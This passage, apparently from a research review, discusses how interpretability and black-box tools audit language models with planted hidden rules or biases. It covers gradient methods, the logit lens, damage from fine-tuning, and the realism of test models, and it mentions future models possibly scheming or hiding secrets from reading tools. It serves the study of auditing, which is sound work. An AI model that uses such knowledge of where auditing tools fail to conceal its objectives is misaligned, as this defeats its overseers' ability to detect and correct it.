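Each figure is uncertain by about two percentage points. When the explanations were truthful, prefill did at least as well as every white-box tool. When the explanations were false, it did slightly worse than no tool, and the auditor named irrelevant facts from the false rule more often than chance. The logit lens, the SAE and circuit tracing (which follows how features influence one another) never reliably helped.

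Gradients and relevance patching did help, whatever the model said about itself. A gradient measures how much the balance between "yes" and "no" would change after a slight change to the input. For one of the ten facts, $f$, its score is

$$g_f = \sum_{t \in f} \left\lVert \frac{\partial (z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, and $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's scores for the two answers. A fact with no influence on the decision should score close to zero. Relevance patching is a refinement that also estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer.

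Zhong and colleagues then examined why the other tools failed. On 80 of the car models, they measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on which fact it was scoring, and how much more depended on whether that fact was part of the rule. For the logit lens, which fact it was scoring explained 47% of the variation, and whether the fact was part of the rule explained another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The lens mostly showed that the prompt mentioned a colour, for instance, whether or not colour was part of the rule. Scores from the SAE tool in the table didn't depend on either factor.

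They also put a limit on how much any tool could help. Let $D$ be the ten decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $\text{Acc}^*$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

The quantity $I$ is the information the tool gives about the decision beyond what the auditor already has. If the explanation already contains everything in the tool's output, $I$ is zero and the best possible auditor gains nothing. A gain of five percentage points requires $I$ to be at least 0.005, in units based on natural logarithms. A real auditor can still benefit from a redundant tool, because its output may include something the auditor had overlooked.

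Planted rules in a small model are simpler than real objectives. Zhong and colleagues argue that this makes their negative results more worrying, because tools that fail in such a favourable setting are unlikely to solve harder cases. That argument is only partly convincing, because the setting does not favour every tool. All ten facts were visible in the prompt, so the logit lens and SAEs had no hidden word to reveal. These tools may be poor at showing which visible fact caused a decision but still useful for finding a concept the prompt never mentions. The same kinds of tool also failed when Karvonen and colleagues tried to predict the behaviour of released models, but that test had no hidden word either.

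### Damage to the test models

A model organism may also be an unfair test because fine-tuning has made it a worse language model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, compared model organisms with the models they were fine-tuned from on general knowledge, conversation quality, the style of their written reasoning and how readily their activations revealed the training objective. They tested models from Pando and the *Lottery* study.

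The researchers found considerable damage in the 80 Pando car models trained without explanations. Conversation quality was 86% of the original's, and the score for natural reasoning was only 47%. A reasoning score of 100% would mean that a judge comparing reasoning on mathematics problems couldn't tell the fine-tuned model from the original. At 47%, the judge was right about 77% of the time. When the researchers asked one model to explain a decision, it wrote nothing, because training had taught it to produce only "yes" or "no".

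Testing questioning on a model that no longer tends to explain itself understates how well it would work on an undamaged model with the same rule. The damage may also have made the logit lens less effective. Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models with DPO, which restored much of their ability, and ran the tools again. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general ability had recovered most, and changes in the quality measures explained an additional 25% of the variation in its improvement. This doesn't establish that the lens would beat ten plain decisions on an undamaged model, but it limits how far Pando's negative result for the lens generalizes.

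Similarly, among the 19 *Lottery* models tested, the logit lens revealed the quirk better in those that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and more conversational quality (0.61). So narrow fine-tuning can make the test easier by leaving an obvious trace of its subject, which helps tools that compare two models. It can also make the test harder by damaging the model in a way that makes the logit lens less informative.

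Some students in the *Lottery* study may have low scores because they are worse models. Szablewski and colleagues checked that a sample of their models' text was coherent and excluded one student that failed, but Wang and colleagues' tests did not cover the students.

### Three medical biases

Wang and colleagues also built their own test from Llama 3.1 8B. They planted one of three biases in each model: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, choosing aggressive treatment when the patient is young, or choosing low doses when the patient is Asian. They trained the models only to choose answers to multiple-choice questions, not to explain their choices. Some of the training examples taught the models to answer normally for other patients.

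This leaves to chance whether a model reveals its bias, whereas Pando fixes that in advance. The researchers asked each model to reason step by step and counted how often it stated the bias when it chose the biased answer. They then had Gemma 4 31B audit 163 models, starting from ten answers in which the bias was present. The more often a model stated its bias, the better the auditor did using questions alone (correlation 0.79). The race bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest, so part of this correlation may reflect differences between the three biases.

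The rate at which a test model states its secret while reasoning helps show whether the secret is too easy to elicit by questioning. If the model does this regularly, success by questioning mostly measures how often the auditor reads the reasoning. But an unplanted bias might appear in a model's reasoning just as often. Researchers should report the rate with the result so that readers can judge which kind of secret the test represents.

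The value of white-box tools also depended on the bias. The auditor could use the Jacobian lens, SAE features or steering towards honesty, but using them took up some of its turns. All three improved the audits of models with the race bias. On models with the age bias, steering lowered the average score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. In one example of the race bias, the Jacobian lens returned "minimal" and "minimizing" as well as words for the patient's background, which pointed to both halves of the bias. A more heavily damaged model gave the same biased answer, but the lens returned only the words for the patient's background.

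However, better-preserved models were sometimes harder to read. Among models with the gender bias, those with better conversational quality tended to have fewer relevant words in the Jacobian lens (a correlation of −0.40), while among models with the race bias, those with better medical knowledge tended to have more (0.49). These correlations are across models trained in different ways, so they don't show that preserving a model's abilities changes how readable it is. But they suggest that a tool's average score over several planted secrets can hide large differences between the secrets.

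### Better test models

The proposed fixes partly conflict. Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over ordinary fine-tuning on target answers, because the models they trained with DPO kept more medical knowledge for all three biases. They advise against mixing in chat data by default, because in all six comparisons it made the models' reasoning look less like the original model's. This happened because the models picked up the style of the added data. With one dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning was in bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original Llama.

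This contradicts Minder and colleagues' advice less than it seems to. The medical models' activations hardly revealed their training objective even without unrelated data mixed in, so mixing had little to remove. One likely reason is that their training data included patients for whom the right behaviour was to ignore the bias, so representing it constantly would not have helped. A developer of test models can measure the traces first and add unrelated data only if the traces are strong.

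Wang and colleagues' other repair weakens the fine-tuning after it has finished. With a LoRA adapter, they multiply the learned correction by a number $q$ between 0 and 1:

$$W' = W + q\,BA$$

Setting $q=1$ gives the fully fine-tuned model, and $q=0$ gives the original. For one model with the age bias, reducing $q$ to 0.8 left the share of biased answers roughly unchanged, at about three quarters. It fell below the researchers' threshold only at 0.6 and lower. Over the full range they tested, medical accuracy recovered from 82% to 97% of the original model's. Models adjusted in this way had the best combined quality scores for all three biases. The researchers warn that optimising these scores too hard could produce models that score well on realism without being realistic.

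Szablewski and colleagues are more concerned that a benchmark include difficult cases. They recommend testing every tool on models trained in many ways, including students of DPO-trained teachers, and reporting how often each model shows its quirk. Training a student takes much less compute than repeating a full stage of training. Pando adds a control for the model's statements about itself and a plain black-box baseline that uses the same examples. A benchmark could combine all of these, although the number of models would grow quickly.

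### What planted secrets are good for

The main argument for model organisms is that researchers know the right answer. Minder and colleagues did much to expose the weaknesses of these models, but they still call them natural testbeds in the forum version of their paper, *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, because researchers know what behaviour they inserted. Knowing the answer also helps researchers work out what a method is detecting, as well as score it. Zhong and colleagues could show that the logit lens was responding to the wrong property of each fact only because they knew which facts the rule used, and nobody could have made that calculation for the censored Qwen models.

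Tests with planted secrets can also be repeated. Szablewski and colleagues retrained their cake-fact OLMo models on the same data in different orders, and the scores barely changed. The differences between training methods are therefore unlikely to come from chance in a single run, though this quirk was already hard to read, so the scores had less room to vary. Researchers can also make hundreds of small models cheaply and publish them, so that others can run a new tool on the same targets. Wang and colleagues re-examined two published sets of models soon after their release and found damage that the original measurements had missed.

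Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, urge caution in extrapolating from narrowly fine-tuned models but defend some uses of them. Companies sometimes fine-tune models on narrow data. OpenAI, for example, has let customers do this and deploy the result. An auditor of such a model could expect traces like those Minder and colleagues found. Cloud and Slocum add that a future model's tendency to scheme might also be salient when it isn't scheming. If so, a trace that is always present would be realistic in some test models.

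Whether planted secrets are a fair test depends on what the test is meant to establish. *On model organisms*, a forum post by a member of Arcadia Impact's alignment team, distinguishes studying a production model to learn about models in general from studying the effects of a particular intervention. A test with planted secrets can show that a tool misses a secret known to be there, or that one way of training makes the same quirk harder to read. It gives much weaker evidence of how often the tool would succeed on a commercial model, because the oracle's accuracy on equally strong quirks ranged from about 5% to over 40% depending on how the model was trained. None of these four studies tested models trained to hide secrets from the reading tool itself.
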